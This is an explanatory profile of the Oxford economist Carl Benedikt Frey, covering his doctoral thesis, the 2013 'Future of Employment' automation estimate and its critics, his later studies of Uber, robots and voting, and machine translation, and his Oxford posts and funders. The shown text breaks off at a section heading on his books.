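# Carl Benedikt Frey: Career, Research and Books

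## Who is Carl Benedikt Frey, and what was Frey trained in?

Carl Benedikt Frey is a Swedish-German economist and economic historian at the University of Oxford who studies how new technology changes work, cities and economic growth. His best-known work is "The Future of Employment", a September 2013 working paper he wrote with Maike Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford who then published as Michael A. Osborne. They estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation, meaning the automation of a job's tasks by computer-controlled equipment, such as warehouse robots or software that sorts insurance claims. The figure describes what such equipment could technically take over, though many readers mistook it for a forecast of how many people would lose their jobs.

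An Oxford academic usually holds several positions. A department or faculty employs them to teach and do research, and a college, which is a self-governing body, elects them to a fellowship. They may also have a role at the Oxford Martin School, a part of the university that funds research programmes across disciplines, often for a few years at a time. Frey's official biography on the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) website, *Dr Carl-Benedikt Frey*, lists all three: a post at the OII, a fellowship of Mansfield College and the direction of a programme at the Oxford Martin School. Each position has its own title and start date, so two accounts of the same career can differ and both be correct.

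### The doctorate

Frey was born in Stockholm, went to school in Lund, in southern Sweden, and studied economics, history and management at Lund University. He then went to Munich, and on his website's *About* page he writes that he "completed his PhD at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition" in 2011. The OII and the Oxford Martin School's *Professor Carl-Benedikt Frey* use the same words, so all three pages probably draw on one text rather than on independent sources.

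The sentence is true only if "at" means where Frey did the research. In Germany only universities can award doctorates, as the Max Planck Society explains in *How do I apply?*, and candidates cannot take their doctoral examination at a Max Planck institute. An institute can offer a place to work, a library, colleagues and sometimes money. The Munich institute takes external doctoral students as scholarship holders and guest researchers, according to the Max Planck Society's *Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition*. Frey may have been there on those terms, but the biographies don't make this clear.

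The Technical University of Berlin awarded Frey's doctorate in 2011, the year that the biographies give. The university is named in a German library catalogue's entry for *Intellectual property rights and the financing of technological innovation* (2013), the book version of the thesis, which carries the note "Zugl.: Berlin, Techn. Univ., Diss., 2011". "Zugl." is short for *zugleich*, "at the same time", and German cataloguers use it when a published book is also a dissertation. Anyone guessing from the Munich address would probably have picked the Ludwig Maximilian University, whose faculties ran a doctoral school jointly with the institute. The Max-Planck-Institut für Immaterialgüter- und Wettbewerbsrecht describes the school in *Tätigkeitsbericht 2010/2011*, its activity report for those two years.

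The institute's name also needs correcting. It became the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition only in January 2014, as it announced in *The Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property and Competition Law in Munich* (2013). From 2002 it was the Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property, Competition and Tax Law. In 2011 the tax lawyers and public-finance economists split off, and the rest became the Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property and Competition Law, according to the institute's own account in *The Institute*. Frey finished the doctorate in 2011, so most of the research must have been done under the 2002 name.

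Frey wrote a thesis on finance at what was then a law institute focused on intellectual property. The institute's modern name suggests an economics department that did not yet exist. In their report for 2010 and 2011, the directors, both lawyers, were still planning a department of innovation economics. They hoped to open it towards the end of 2012, but it opened in 2013.

Frey earned his doctorate in Munich, not at Lund, where he had studied earlier. He later taught at Lund and has kept an honorary affiliation with its economic historians.

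### What the thesis argued

Companies that depend on research have trouble raising money because much of what they own is knowledge, which outsiders find hard to judge. International accounting rules add to the difficulty because they allow a firm to record development costs as an asset but require it to treat research spending as an expense. An investor who cannot tell a promising laboratory from a hopeless one will want a higher return for the risk. That return is the firm's cost of capital, and if it is too high, some good projects never start.

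Frey proposes disclosure as the remedy. He argues that if companies publish more about their patents and how they manage them, investors can price the companies better, which lowers the cost of capital for technology firms. Cheaper capital then leads to more innovation and, eventually, economic growth. Frey gives governments a key role in bringing this about. The book ends with a chapter on "forward-looking" financial reporting, which gives investors information about future earnings as well as past ones.

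The evidence is much narrower than that conclusion. Two of the three empirical chapters deal with the pharmaceutical industry. The first is an exploratory study of patent management and company valuation, and the second examines disclosures and share prices. Drug makers are a sensible place to begin because a single patent can protect a whole product, but this also makes them unusual, so the results may not apply to software or machinery. Share prices alone are also not enough to show that better disclosure makes an economy grow.

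Knut Blind of the Technical University of Berlin calls the book "a major contribution" on the publisher's page. He had worked with Frey on the remaining empirical chapter.

### Patents and credit ratings

That chapter, on how credit rating agencies value patents, shares its title, *Patent information and corporate credit ratings*, with a talk that Peter Neuhäusler, Frey and Blind prepared for a November 2011 conference at the US patent office. Neuhäusler worked at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Karlsruhe and, like Blind, at the Technical University of Berlin. A full article on the same question, *Patents and corporate credit risk*, came out in *Industrial and Corporate Change* in July 2019.

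Economists already knew that stock markets reward companies for their patents. Frey, Neuhäusler and Blind asked whether lenders value patents too. Lenders might not, because they get only the agreed interest even if a risky project succeeds, while shareholders share in the gains. Lenders therefore worry mainly about whether the company can pay. Patents may still help them because they can be sold if the borrower fails. The bankrupt telecoms firm Nortel, for example, raised 4.5 billion dollars for its creditors by selling its wireless patents. But patents also bring lawsuits, and the rating agency Standard & Poor's adjusts its ratings for the risk of litigation.

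The researchers began with a British ranking of 500 companies that spend heavily on research. They kept the US firms with a Standard & Poor's rating and complete data, which left 155 firms and 1,348 yearly observations between 1990 and 2007. Large companies dominate the sample. For each firm and year they measured three things:

- the number of patents that the US patent office granted to the firm;
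- the average number of forward citations, which are references to a patent in later patents, counted over four years;
- the average "family size", the number of patent offices at which the firm had filed the same invention.

Ratings have an order but no fixed distance between the steps, so an ordinary regression does not suit them. The paper instead used an ordered probit model, which assumes that each rating reflects a hidden score for creditworthiness, y* = xβ + ε, where x holds the firm's characteristics, β their weights and ε a normally distributed error. The model also estimates cut-points along the scale, and a firm's rating depends on which two cut-points its score falls between. A characteristic with a positive weight goes with a better rating. The model also accounted for sales, profitability, several measures of debt, the industry and the year.

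| Measure | Weight (β) | Standard error | Weight × one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents granted, in thousands | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.16 |
| Average family size | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.13 |
| Average forward citations | −0.039 | 0.023 | −0.13 |
| Research spending as a share of sales | −2.12 | 0.827 | −0.21 |

Firms had better ratings if they held more patents or protected their inventions in more countries. Firms whose patents were cited more often by later patents had worse ratings. This surprised the authors, because economists normally treat citations as a sign of a valuable patent, and investors pay more for firms with highly cited patents. The citation result is also fairly weak, because its weight, like the one for number of countries, is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, the loosest of the usual thresholds.

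Frey and colleagues proposed that the risk of lawsuits explains this. The economists Lanjouw and Schankerman had shown that heavily cited patents are more likely to end in a lawsuit, and another estimate put the average cost to the alleged infringer at $28.7 million. A lender shares that loss but not the profits from the invention. A firm with a large patent portfolio can settle disputes by swapping licences. On this reading, lenders value patents more as insurance against lawsuits than for the growth they promise. That would explain why heavy research spending, which also promises growth, goes with worse ratings.

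One of the checks, which split the firms by how often companies in their industry face patent suits, supports this neat story. The penalty for citations was statistically significant in the 72 firms from litigious industries, such as electronics, computers and instruments, but smaller and not significant in the other 83.

The same split is a problem for the insurance part of the explanation, though. If a large patent portfolio protects a firm against lawsuits, it should matter most where lawsuits are common, but in the litigious industries the benefit of having more patents was not statistically significant. The authors infer that citations are the better indicator for rating agencies, which does not resolve the problem.

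A second argument for insurance depends on the choice of units. Frey and colleagues write that portfolio size has a much larger effect than the two measures of patent value. But the patent count is in thousands, and few firms in the sample received close to a thousand patents in a year. The last column of the table adjusts for the units by multiplying each weight by the typical spread of its measure, and the three patent effects are then similar in size.

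Citations may not hurt individual firms at all. When the authors compared each firm's citations with the average for its industry, the negative effect disappeared. They concluded that rating agencies may be marking down whole industries in which lawsuits are common. The benefit of a large portfolio was stronger in the 1990s and not significant from 2000 to 2007.

The paper does not claim to show cause and effect, and it calls for research that links ratings to actual lawsuits. Without that research, the lawsuit explanation for the citation penalty is plausible, but the insurance theory is much weaker. The paper advises governments to reduce the legal uncertainty around patents so that firms need not spend research money on building defensive portfolios.

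### Lund again, and the first Oxford post

After the doctorate, Frey returned to Lund to teach from 2012 to 2014, this time in the Department of Economic History. Frey's Oxford career began before that teaching ended. The publisher Edward Elgar's page for the 2013 book lists Frey as a research fellow of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. The short official biographies omit this post and go straight from the PhD to the programme on the future of work that Frey later founded.

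The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and directed the earlier programme, which the Oxford Martin School funded from 2011 to 2015. Its members came from fields including moral philosophy, artificial intelligence, decision theory, genomics and nanotechnology, and Frey, an economist who had written about patents and bond ratings, was an unusual recruit. The school writes in *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* that they tried to look thirty to fifty years ahead. Their subjects included machine superintelligence, synthetic biology and surveillance.

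In the spring of 2012, the programme advertised a postdoctoral fellowship on the socio-economic impacts of technological change, for one year full-time or two years part-time. It named economics first among the suitable backgrounds. The description fits Frey well, and the part-time option would have left room for teaching in Lund. This evidence is only circumstantial, and Frey does not mention the vacancy in his own biography.

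Frey's research there soon moved from the financing of new technology to its effects on workers and cities. When the School later selected the programme's most notable research, it chose Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Frey's work on technology and employment with Maike Osborne and with the economic historian Thor Berger.

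## What did Frey find with Maike Osborne, Thor Berger and others?

Maike Osborne, who wrote the 2013 study with Frey, is a professor of machine learning and a fellow of Exeter College, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Professor Maike Osborne*. She specialises in Gaussian processes, statistical methods that can learn from few examples and estimate the uncertainty in their predictions. Her algorithms have helped astronomers detect planets in distant solar systems and helped self-driving cars detect when roadworks have made their maps out of date, according to the University of Oxford's *Maike Osborne*.

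### How the 2013 study worked

Economists had mostly assumed that computers take over routine work, meaning tasks that follow explicit rules. Driving was a standard example of what computers could not do. In 2004 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn across traffic, and six years later Google announced that it had driverless cars. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, therefore started from the other end. They assumed that machines could learn almost any task from enough data, except where engineers were stuck. They identified three such bottlenecks and chose nine measures to represent them:

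- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job involves cramped spaces;
- creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts;
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

The bottlenecks came partly from a workshop called "Machines and Employment", which Oxford's engineering department hosted with Bostrom's programme. In the study's first footnote, Frey and Osborne thank fifteen people for their suggestions, including Bostrom, his colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, and the economists Claudia Goldin and David Dorn. They do not specify there which of the fifteen attended the workshop or helped to judge the occupations.

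The data came from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks of each occupation and rates the abilities it needs. On the scale for manual dexterity, for example, screwing in a light bulb is a low level and performing open-heart surgery is a high one. Frey and Osborne ended up with 702 occupations, which covered 97 per cent of US employment.

With a group of machine-learning researchers, they then read the task descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each occupation by hand. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. Waiters, for example, got a 0. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about.

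A Gaussian process classifier extended these 70 judgements to the rest. Each occupation is a point in a space with nine dimensions, one for each measure. The classifier fits a smooth surface, f, over that space, which is high near occupations labelled 1 and low near those labelled 0. It then turns the height of the surface at an occupation's position x into a probability:

P(computerisable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x)))

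The probability is one half where f is zero, and the model defaults to one half far from any labelled example. The function f can also be nonlinear, so one ability may matter only when another is high.

The smoothing overrode the hand label for waiters. Their nine ratings resembled those of occupations that the researchers had labelled 1, so the model gave them 0.94. Frey and Osborne counted every occupation above 0.7 as high risk, so the 47 per cent included all US waiters, more than two million people.

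| Occupation | Hand label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 0 | 0.0042 |
| Mathematicians | none | 0.047 |
| Interpreters and translators | none | 0.38 |
| Personal care aides | none | 0.74 |
| Hunters and trappers | 0 | 0.77 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 1 | 0.89 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 0.94 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1 | 0.94 |

Frey and Osborne later cited the waiterless restaurant chain Eatsa as proof that the model had been right about waiters. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019, and a few such restaurants were never evidence that machines could do a waiter's whole job. The model's prediction also differed from the label for hunters and trappers, and it is harder to argue that the model was right about them.

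To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, against 0.827 for a simpler linear model. This is a good result, but it only measures how well the model reproduces the researchers' opinions about what machines could do, including any mistaken ones.

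### What 47 per cent means

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of US workers in 2010 had occupations that their model scored above 0.7. The estimate leaves out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer automates. It also leaves out any new jobs the technology creates.

The number depends heavily on the cut-off, and nothing in the method makes 0.7 the right choice. In *Behind the headline number*, the Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019) calculated that a cut-off of 0.5 would have put 64 per cent of jobs at high risk, and a cut-off of 0.9 only 31 per cent.

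Frey and Osborne have complained ever since that people misread the estimate as a forecast. In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), they wrote, "Our study wasn't even a prediction," and pointed out that the original paper didn't try to estimate how many jobs would actually go. That is true, but the paper's wording contributed to the misreading. It described the high-risk jobs as ones that machines could take over "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", and even suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline.

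### The 9 per cent estimate

The best-known objection is that machines take over tasks but rarely whole occupations. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) made this case in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, using an international survey of what individual workers do at work. Two people with the same job title may do quite different work, but Frey and Osborne (2013) treated them as identical.

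Arntz and colleagues assigned the 2013 probabilities to the American workers in the survey. They then estimated how those probabilities varied with each worker's tasks, education, income, sex and firm size, and used the result to predict a new probability for each worker. Most of the predictions moved towards the middle of the scale. Only 9 per cent of US workers still had a probability above 70 per cent, and the average across 21 countries was also 9 per cent.

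They illustrate the difference with bookkeepers, who had a probability of 0.98 in the 2013 study. Only 24 per cent of bookkeepers work without either teamwork or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, whose probability was 0.92, the share is 4 per cent.

These examples are weaker than they look, because contact with other people does not always protect a job. Frey and Osborne had already noted in 2013 that self-service technology had largely replaced cashiers, even though cashiers deal with customers face to face.

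In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey doubted that the work of taxi drivers or cashiers varies enough to explain such a gap. Companies also simplify work to suit new machines. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries adopted the tractor. Their sharpest criticism was that the Mannheim model includes workers' personal characteristics, and so rates a female taxi driver with a PhD as less at risk of being replaced by self-driving cars than a man who has driven for decades.

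By then the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that had commissioned the Mannheim paper, had a newer study that put the share at 14 per cent without using demographic characteristics. Osborne and Frey asked the OECD to publish figures on how much risk varied within each occupation. Frey made the same complaint to the New Statesman (2020) two years later.

Coelli and Borland, who are critical of the 2013 study, partly support Frey here. They found that the gap between 47 and 9 per cent does not seem to come from differences between workers in the same occupation. The survey sorts workers into only 39 broad groups, which blurs the differences between occupations and pulls the extreme scores towards the middle. The 9 per cent estimate also relies on the same 70 hand labels as the original, so it is not independent. The task-based objection is right in principle, but 9 per cent is probably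 too low as a correction of the original estimate.

### Were the labels right?

Coelli and Borland themselves criticize those labels. The researchers who assigned them marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the official job description includes interpreting records, giving advice and designing accounting systems. They also assumed that the data would be available, although collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. The model gave higher risks to occupations that need more dexterity, which is odd if dexterity is a bottleneck to automation.

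Coelli and Borland then compared the scores with US employment growth between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 per cent in high-risk occupations and 10.9 per cent in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Employment of personal care aides, a high-risk occupation, nearly doubled. Across the full range of probabilities, occupations with higher scores did grow significantly more slowly, but that relationship largely disappeared once the two economists sorted jobs by the older distinctions between routine and non-routine, manual and cognitive work.

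Frey and Osborne had introduced their method because they thought the older categories inadequate for the new technology, but up to 2018 the older categories predicted employment better. However, five years is a short test of a claim about one or two decades, and Frey and Osborne never promised to predict employment.

### Who used it

Governments and banks took up the method quickly. The fullest account is the University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, a case study that Oxford submitted to the British government's assessment of university research. Universities write these documents to show off their influence, but this one gives specific examples:

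- President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers matched the probabilities to hourly wages and used the result to argue for more training and education.
- The Bank of England's chief economist said in a 2015 speech that up to 15 million British and 80 million American jobs were at risk.
- The World Bank estimated in 2016 that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries were susceptible, though lower wages and slower adoption would soften the effect.
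- The BBC built an online tool, "Will a robot take your job?", with Frey and Osborne's help. It had 1.3 million views on its first day.

The World Bank's use goes furthest beyond the evidence, because the 70 labels describe American occupations and a shop worker in a poor country may do very different work from one in Ohio. The BBC tool's problem was that it gave people a personal probability from a model whose only information about them was their job title.

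In 2019 *The Economist* called Frey "an accidental doom-monger", which is a fair summary of how the number travelled.

### The 2024 reappraisal

After ChatGPT's release, Frey and Osborne (2024) returned to their three bottlenecks in *Generative AI and the future of work*. They released the working paper in September 2023, and the *Brown Journal of World Affairs* published the article in February 2024. The press release, *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* (Frey, 2023), opens with the claim that the two had "predicted" that 47 per cent of jobs were at risk, although they had rejected that word in 2018.

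They conceded that language models had made real progress on social and creative tasks. Frey's new rule of thumb was that if people can do a task remotely, AI can potentially do it too. In-person contact would therefore become more valuable. For example, if AI writes everyone's love letters, the first date matters more. They also expected AI to help less skilled workers most, by lifting poor writing to an average standard, which would increase competition and could lower wages. Meyer (2023) reported in *Fortune*, in *'Generative AI is not yet an automation technology'*, that they declined to give a new headline figure.

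Frey and Osborne argue that AI does well when it has plenty of data and something definite to maximise, such as the score in a video game. It can imitate Shakespeare because his plays already exist. But in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, they ask what the machine should optimise "if you want to create something genuinely new". Frey told Meyer that the technology suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs".

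They thought that AI was unlikely to clear these hurdles soon without a major breakthrough. Models had already been trained on much of the internet, the steady growth in computing power was likely to slow around 2025, and training used a lot of energy. They proposed a tax on data to encourage methods that need less of it.

Mathematics is a hard test of this view. The 2013 study estimated mathematicians' probability of automation at only 0.047 because their work requires creative intelligence. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In December an Anthropic model constructed a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The site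 Matemáticas y sus fronteras described the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

Frey and Osborne could answer that a proof has a clear goal, since it is either valid or not, and that people chose the problems. That defence saves the argument about goals but leaves it covering much less creative work. Much of the work people call creative, especially in science and engineering, consists of finding a new answer to a question someone has already posed. The claim about face-to-face contact has held up better, because proofs have no bearing on it.

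### Cities, taxis and votes: the work with Thor Berger

The 2013 study was about the future, so there were no outcomes to check it against. Frey's papers with Thor Berger, an economic historian from Lund, are easier to test because they examine technologies that had already arrived.

In *Did the Computer Revolution Shift the Fortunes of U.S. Cities?* (2016), Berger and Frey identified new kinds of jobs from titles added to the official US classifications. They compared cities by the skills their workers had before computers spread. After 1980, the new kinds of jobs increasingly appeared in cities whose workers already did abstract, analytical work. Cities that had specialised in routine work fell behind, which helps explain why incomes across American cities stopped converging.

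In *Industrial Renewal in the 21st Century* (2017), however, Berger and Frey found that only about 0.5 per cent of US workers in 2010 were in industries that had not existed in 2000. Most of these industries were digital, and they clustered in places with many graduates.

Berger and Frey wrote their next two papers with Chinchih Chen, a fellow of Frey's Oxford programme. In *Drivers of Disruption?*, Berger, Chen and Frey (2018) studied how Uber's arrival in American cities affected taxi drivers. Uber entered cities at different times, so they could compare the change in drivers' earnings in cities it had just entered with the change in cities it had not yet entered. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if earnings in both groups of cities would otherwise have moved in parallel. Using census survey data, they found that the earnings of employed taxi drivers fell by roughly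 10 per cent relative to the comparison cities, with no clear fall in the number of jobs.

In their 2013 study, Frey and Osborne put taxi drivers' probability of automation at 0.89 because they expected cars to drive themselves. Instead, an app cut drivers' pay by letting more people do the work. In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne warned that AI could lower wages in the same way, by making skilled work easier to enter.

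In their second paper with Chen, *Political Machinery* (2018), Frey and Berger asked whether robots swung the 2016 US presidential election. The three measured each area's exposure by combining its mix of industries with the spread of industrial robots in each industry. They related exposure to the change in the Republican vote since 2012, controlling for other possible causes such as Chinese imports and offshoring. Donald Trump gained more on the 2012 Republican vote in areas with more exposure. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the election.

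Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a small shift in votes was enough to change the result, and many other things could have caused a shift that size. The data also describe areas, not individual voters, so they cannot show that the people who lost work to robots were the ones who changed sides. The link between robots and the Trump vote is credible, but the claim about the election result is much less certain.

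### Remote teams and translators

Two later studies address the reappraisal's main themes. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2023), Yiling Lin, Frey and Lingfei Wu examined 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century, and compared teams working in one place with teams spread over several. They measured breakthroughs by whether later authors cited a paper without also citing the earlier work it had built on, which suggests that the paper had replaced that work.

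Across all fields, periods and team sizes, remote teams were less likely to produce breakthroughs. Their members also did more technical work and less conceptual work. This fits Frey's belief in the value of meeting in person, but teams choose how to work, and projects that suit remote collaboration may be more incremental to begin with.

The other study looks at translators, whose job the 2013 model had placed in its middle band. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States that differed in their uptake of Google Translate. For each additional percentage point of uptake, translators' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that without machine translation the country would have added about 28,000 more translators' jobs between 2010 and 2023. The number of translators still grew over the period,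 so the harm was mainly that fewer new jobs were created. Demand for foreign-language skills in other occupations also grew more slowly where people used machine translation more.

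## Which posts and advisory roles has Frey held since 2012?

By the summer of 2026 Frey held positions at five Oxford institutions. Two of the positions were named after the donor who supported them.

| From | Position | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Economics Associate, Nuffield College | none named |
| 2012 | Senior Fellow, Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford | none named |
| January 2015 | Director of the Programme on Technology and Employment, now the Future of Work Programme, at the Oxford Martin School | Citi |
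| May 2023 | Associate Professor of AI and Work at the OII, with a fellowship of Mansfield College | Dieter Schwarz Foundation |
| Summer 2026 | Professor of Political Economy and Technology at the OII | Dieter Schwarz Foundation |

### Nuffield and INET Oxford

The Oxford Internet Institute dates the first two positions, at Nuffield College and the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET Oxford), to 2012, the year Frey began teaching in Lund. Nuffield is a graduate college for the social sciences, and INET Oxford is a research centre where economists work with people from other disciplines. Neither position seems to have been full-time, since Frey was teaching in Sweden and joined Bostrom's programme at about the same time.

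Frey has kept both. INET Oxford lists him among its people, along with articles he wrote with colleagues from his other posts. Two of these articles appeared in 2020: "China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance", with Osborne, and one on Covid-19 and democracy, with Chinchih Chen and Giorgio Presidente.

### The programme Citi paid for

Frey was based mainly at the Oxford Martin School for most of the following decade. In January 2015 the school set up the Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment with support from Citi, the American bank. The date comes from *Preparing societies for the future of work*, the school's November 2026 account of the programme's influence.

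The programme launched with a report for Citi, *Technology at Work*, in which Frey and Osborne examined how innovation and work were changing and what this meant for employment and society. The subject was close to that of their 2013 study, but the report was written for investors and business leaders. The programme and Citi produced seven editions between 2015 and 2023, with later ones covering e-commerce and remote work. Frey published the work he wanted other economists to judge, such as the Uber study, outside the series.

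The school later renamed the programme, which is now the Oxford Martin Programme on the Future of Work. Frey's short biographies use only the new name and list him as founder of "the programme on the Future of Work", which is the programme that opened in 2015 under the older name. Frey and Osborne led it as co-directors. Oxford biographies now list Frey as its director rather than co-director, although the school still referred to "the programme's directors" in November 2026.

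The school's list of the programme's achievements includes earlier work. It begins with the White House, the Bank of England, the World Bank and the BBC using Frey and Osborne's method. The White House analysis, for instance, found that 83 per cent of US jobs paying under $20 an hour faced pressure from automation, against 4 per cent of those paying over $40. All four relied on the 2013 study, which came out sixteen months before the programme existed. The school's wording allows for this by referring to "the programme and the research on which it builds".

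Citi's support for the programme began too late to have funded the 47 per cent estimate.

The Citi series, the *Nature* study of remote teams and a report called *The Future of Skills* are more directly the programme's work. *The Future of Skills* informed an educational programme for young people in Poland and classroom materials for teachers. Frey also hosts speakers at the school, including the economist Maximilian Kasy, who gave a talk in March 2026 on who benefits from AI.

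### The Oxford Internet Institute

On 20 March 2023 the OII announced that it had appointed Frey as Dieter Schwarz Associate Professor of AI and Work (Frey, 2023). He moved from a grant-funded research programme to a department that teaches students and supervises doctorates, but he continued to direct the Future of Work Programme.

According to the press release, the job is to do "data-led research" that advances academic and public debate about what AI and related technologies mean for work and the economy. That is broad enough to cover nearly everything Frey had done since 2013. He offers to supervise doctorates on more specific topics, several of which continue his earlier papers. The topics include remote work and cities, automation and populism, and the political economy of technological change. He has also taught a course at the OII on the role of data in society.

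The sources differ by at most a month on when Frey started. The press release and the Mansfield College notice both give 1 May 2023, but they share a text and count as one source. His OII profile lists the post as beginning in April. The May date is more precise, but both notices came out before he arrived, and the start date could have changed.

The post came with a fellowship at Mansfield and a seat on its Governing Body, the group of fellows who run the college. This is a fuller membership than his association with Nuffield.

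Dieter Schwarz is the German billionaire who built up the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. His charitable foundation mainly funds education and science, much of it in and around his home city of Heilbronn. The press release does not include the amount or duration of the foundation's funding to Oxford.

### Associate professor or professor?

Associate professor is the ordinary grade for an established academic at Oxford, and full professor is a separate, higher title. Associate professors often go by "Professor" in conversation and on websites, which is why the OII's profile has "Dr Carl-Benedikt Frey" and the Oxford Martin School's has "Professor Carl-Benedikt Frey" above the same 2023 post.

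Frey seems to have received a new title in the summer of 2026. INET Oxford's website still gave his 2023 title in late July, as did the Oxford Martin School's on 4 August. By 10 August the front page of his own website, *Prof. Carl-Benedikt Frey*, gave his title as "Dieter Schwarz Professor of Political Economy and Technology". By 23 August the Oxford Martin School was also using the new title, in its speaker note for a recorded lecture, *Book talk* (2025).

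Frey gave that lecture in October 2025, so dating the title from the page would put it about ten months too early. The school probably attaches speakers' current biographies to old events, because its main profile of Frey still listed him as an associate professor long after the lecture. The school also writes "Dieter Schwarz Foundation Professor", while Frey omits "Foundation". Either way, he is now Professor of Political Economy and Technology, and pages that still list him as "Associate Professor of AI and Work", such as the World Economic Forum's *Carl-Benedikt Frey*, are out of date.

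How he got the title is less certain. Each year Oxford runs an exercise in which its academics can apply to become full professors while staying in the same job. According to the university's *Recognition of Distinction*, the new title does not change a person's duties, though an associate professor who succeeds normally gets an allowance and can be considered for merit pay.

Several things point to this route. The timing fits, since Exeter College's *Professorial recognition for two Exeter Fellows* (2026) appeared on 6 August, four days before the date by which Frey's website had changed. Titles awarded this way can include a donor's name, as the Faculty of Theology and Religion gained an "A.G. Leventis Professor of Eastern Christian Studies" in the same exercise. Mariarosaria Taddeo, from Frey's own department, the OII, also became Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies this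 way, according to the University of Oxford's *Recognition of Distinction 2023*.

None of these notices is about Frey, and Oxford also fills some professorships by open competition. The annual exercise is the most likely explanation, but that is a guess. If it is right, Frey has the same job as before, with a higher rank and a title that no longer mentions AI.

### Memberships

Frey's biographies list three international bodies. He joined the first two in 2019.

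- The Global Future Council on the New Economic Agenda was a panel of experts at the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that organises the Davos meetings. The Forum uses such panels to discuss policy and suggest ideas.
- The Bretton Woods Committee is a private association in Washington that supports the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and similar institutions. Its members are mostly former officials, financiers and academics.
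- The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, to which he belonged from 2020 to 2022, brought together governments and outside experts to guide the responsible development and use of AI. The OECD hosted it.

Frey's contribution to any of these bodies is hard to identify, because such bodies mostly publish as groups and his official biographies do not connect him with a particular report or recommendation. The biographies also give no end date for the first two memberships, but the Oxford Martin School now writes that Frey "has served" on all three, which suggests that the memberships have ended.

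He is also one of tens of thousands of fellows of the Royal Society of Arts, a London charity.

### Advice and consulting

The biographies also describe Frey as an adviser and consultant to the United Nations, the European Commission, the OECD, the G20 and several Fortune 500 companies. They give no dates, fees or company names, so the work could have been anything from a long contract to an afternoon's briefing.

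The OECD published some of this work in 2016, in a working paper by Berger and Frey on digital technology, the decline of manufacturing and the future of work.

His advice to the British Parliament is easier to follow, because its committees publish transcripts of what witnesses tell them. According to the Oxford Martin School, the programme's directors have appeared before committees several times:

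- in 2016, for a House of Commons inquiry into robotics and artificial intelligence;
- in 2025, for a House of Lords inquiry into working from home;
- in 2026, for a Commons inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce.

The school does not separate Frey's appearances from Osborne's. It also links the 2013 study to government policy through the Taylor Review, an official review of working practices that drew on the study. The government then used the review in its Good Work Plan of 2018. The review had many other sources, so this shows that officials read the study but not that it changed what they did.

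Frey also gives paid talks, as many economists with popular books do. On its *Carl Frey* page, the agency Speakers Associates invites event organisers to check his availability and state their budget for his fee.

### What the donors might want

Citi and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation both have links to businesses with a stake in the automation Frey studies. Citi employs many people in office work that software can take over, and advises clients who invest in that software. Schwarz made his money in shops, and the 2013 study rated shop sales staff as at high risk of automation. His retail group has also moved into cloud computing.

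But it isn't obvious what conclusion either donor would want. A company that gains from automation might want research that makes automation look inevitable, or research that reassures its staff. Frey's results during the Citi years did not make new technology look good. He and his co-authors found that Uber had cut taxi drivers' earnings and that places with more exposure to robots had swung towards Trump.

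A donor can more easily influence which questions a researcher takes up and who hears the answers. *Technology at Work*, for example, put Frey's research in front of investors for eight years. Readers can see Citi's name on the series and allow for that, but they can't do the same for his consulting because his biographies don't name the companies that paid him.

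## What do Frey's books argue, and how were they received?

The 47 per cent estimate left out politics, though regulation or public resistance can keep a working machine out of use for decades. Frey's two books for general readers, both published by Princeton University Press, are largely about when that happens and what is lost as a result. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), he writes about workers who lose from new machines and governments that side with or against them. In *How Progress Ends* (2025), he asks why countries that lead the world in technology tend to lose that lead.

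### Replacing workers or enabling them

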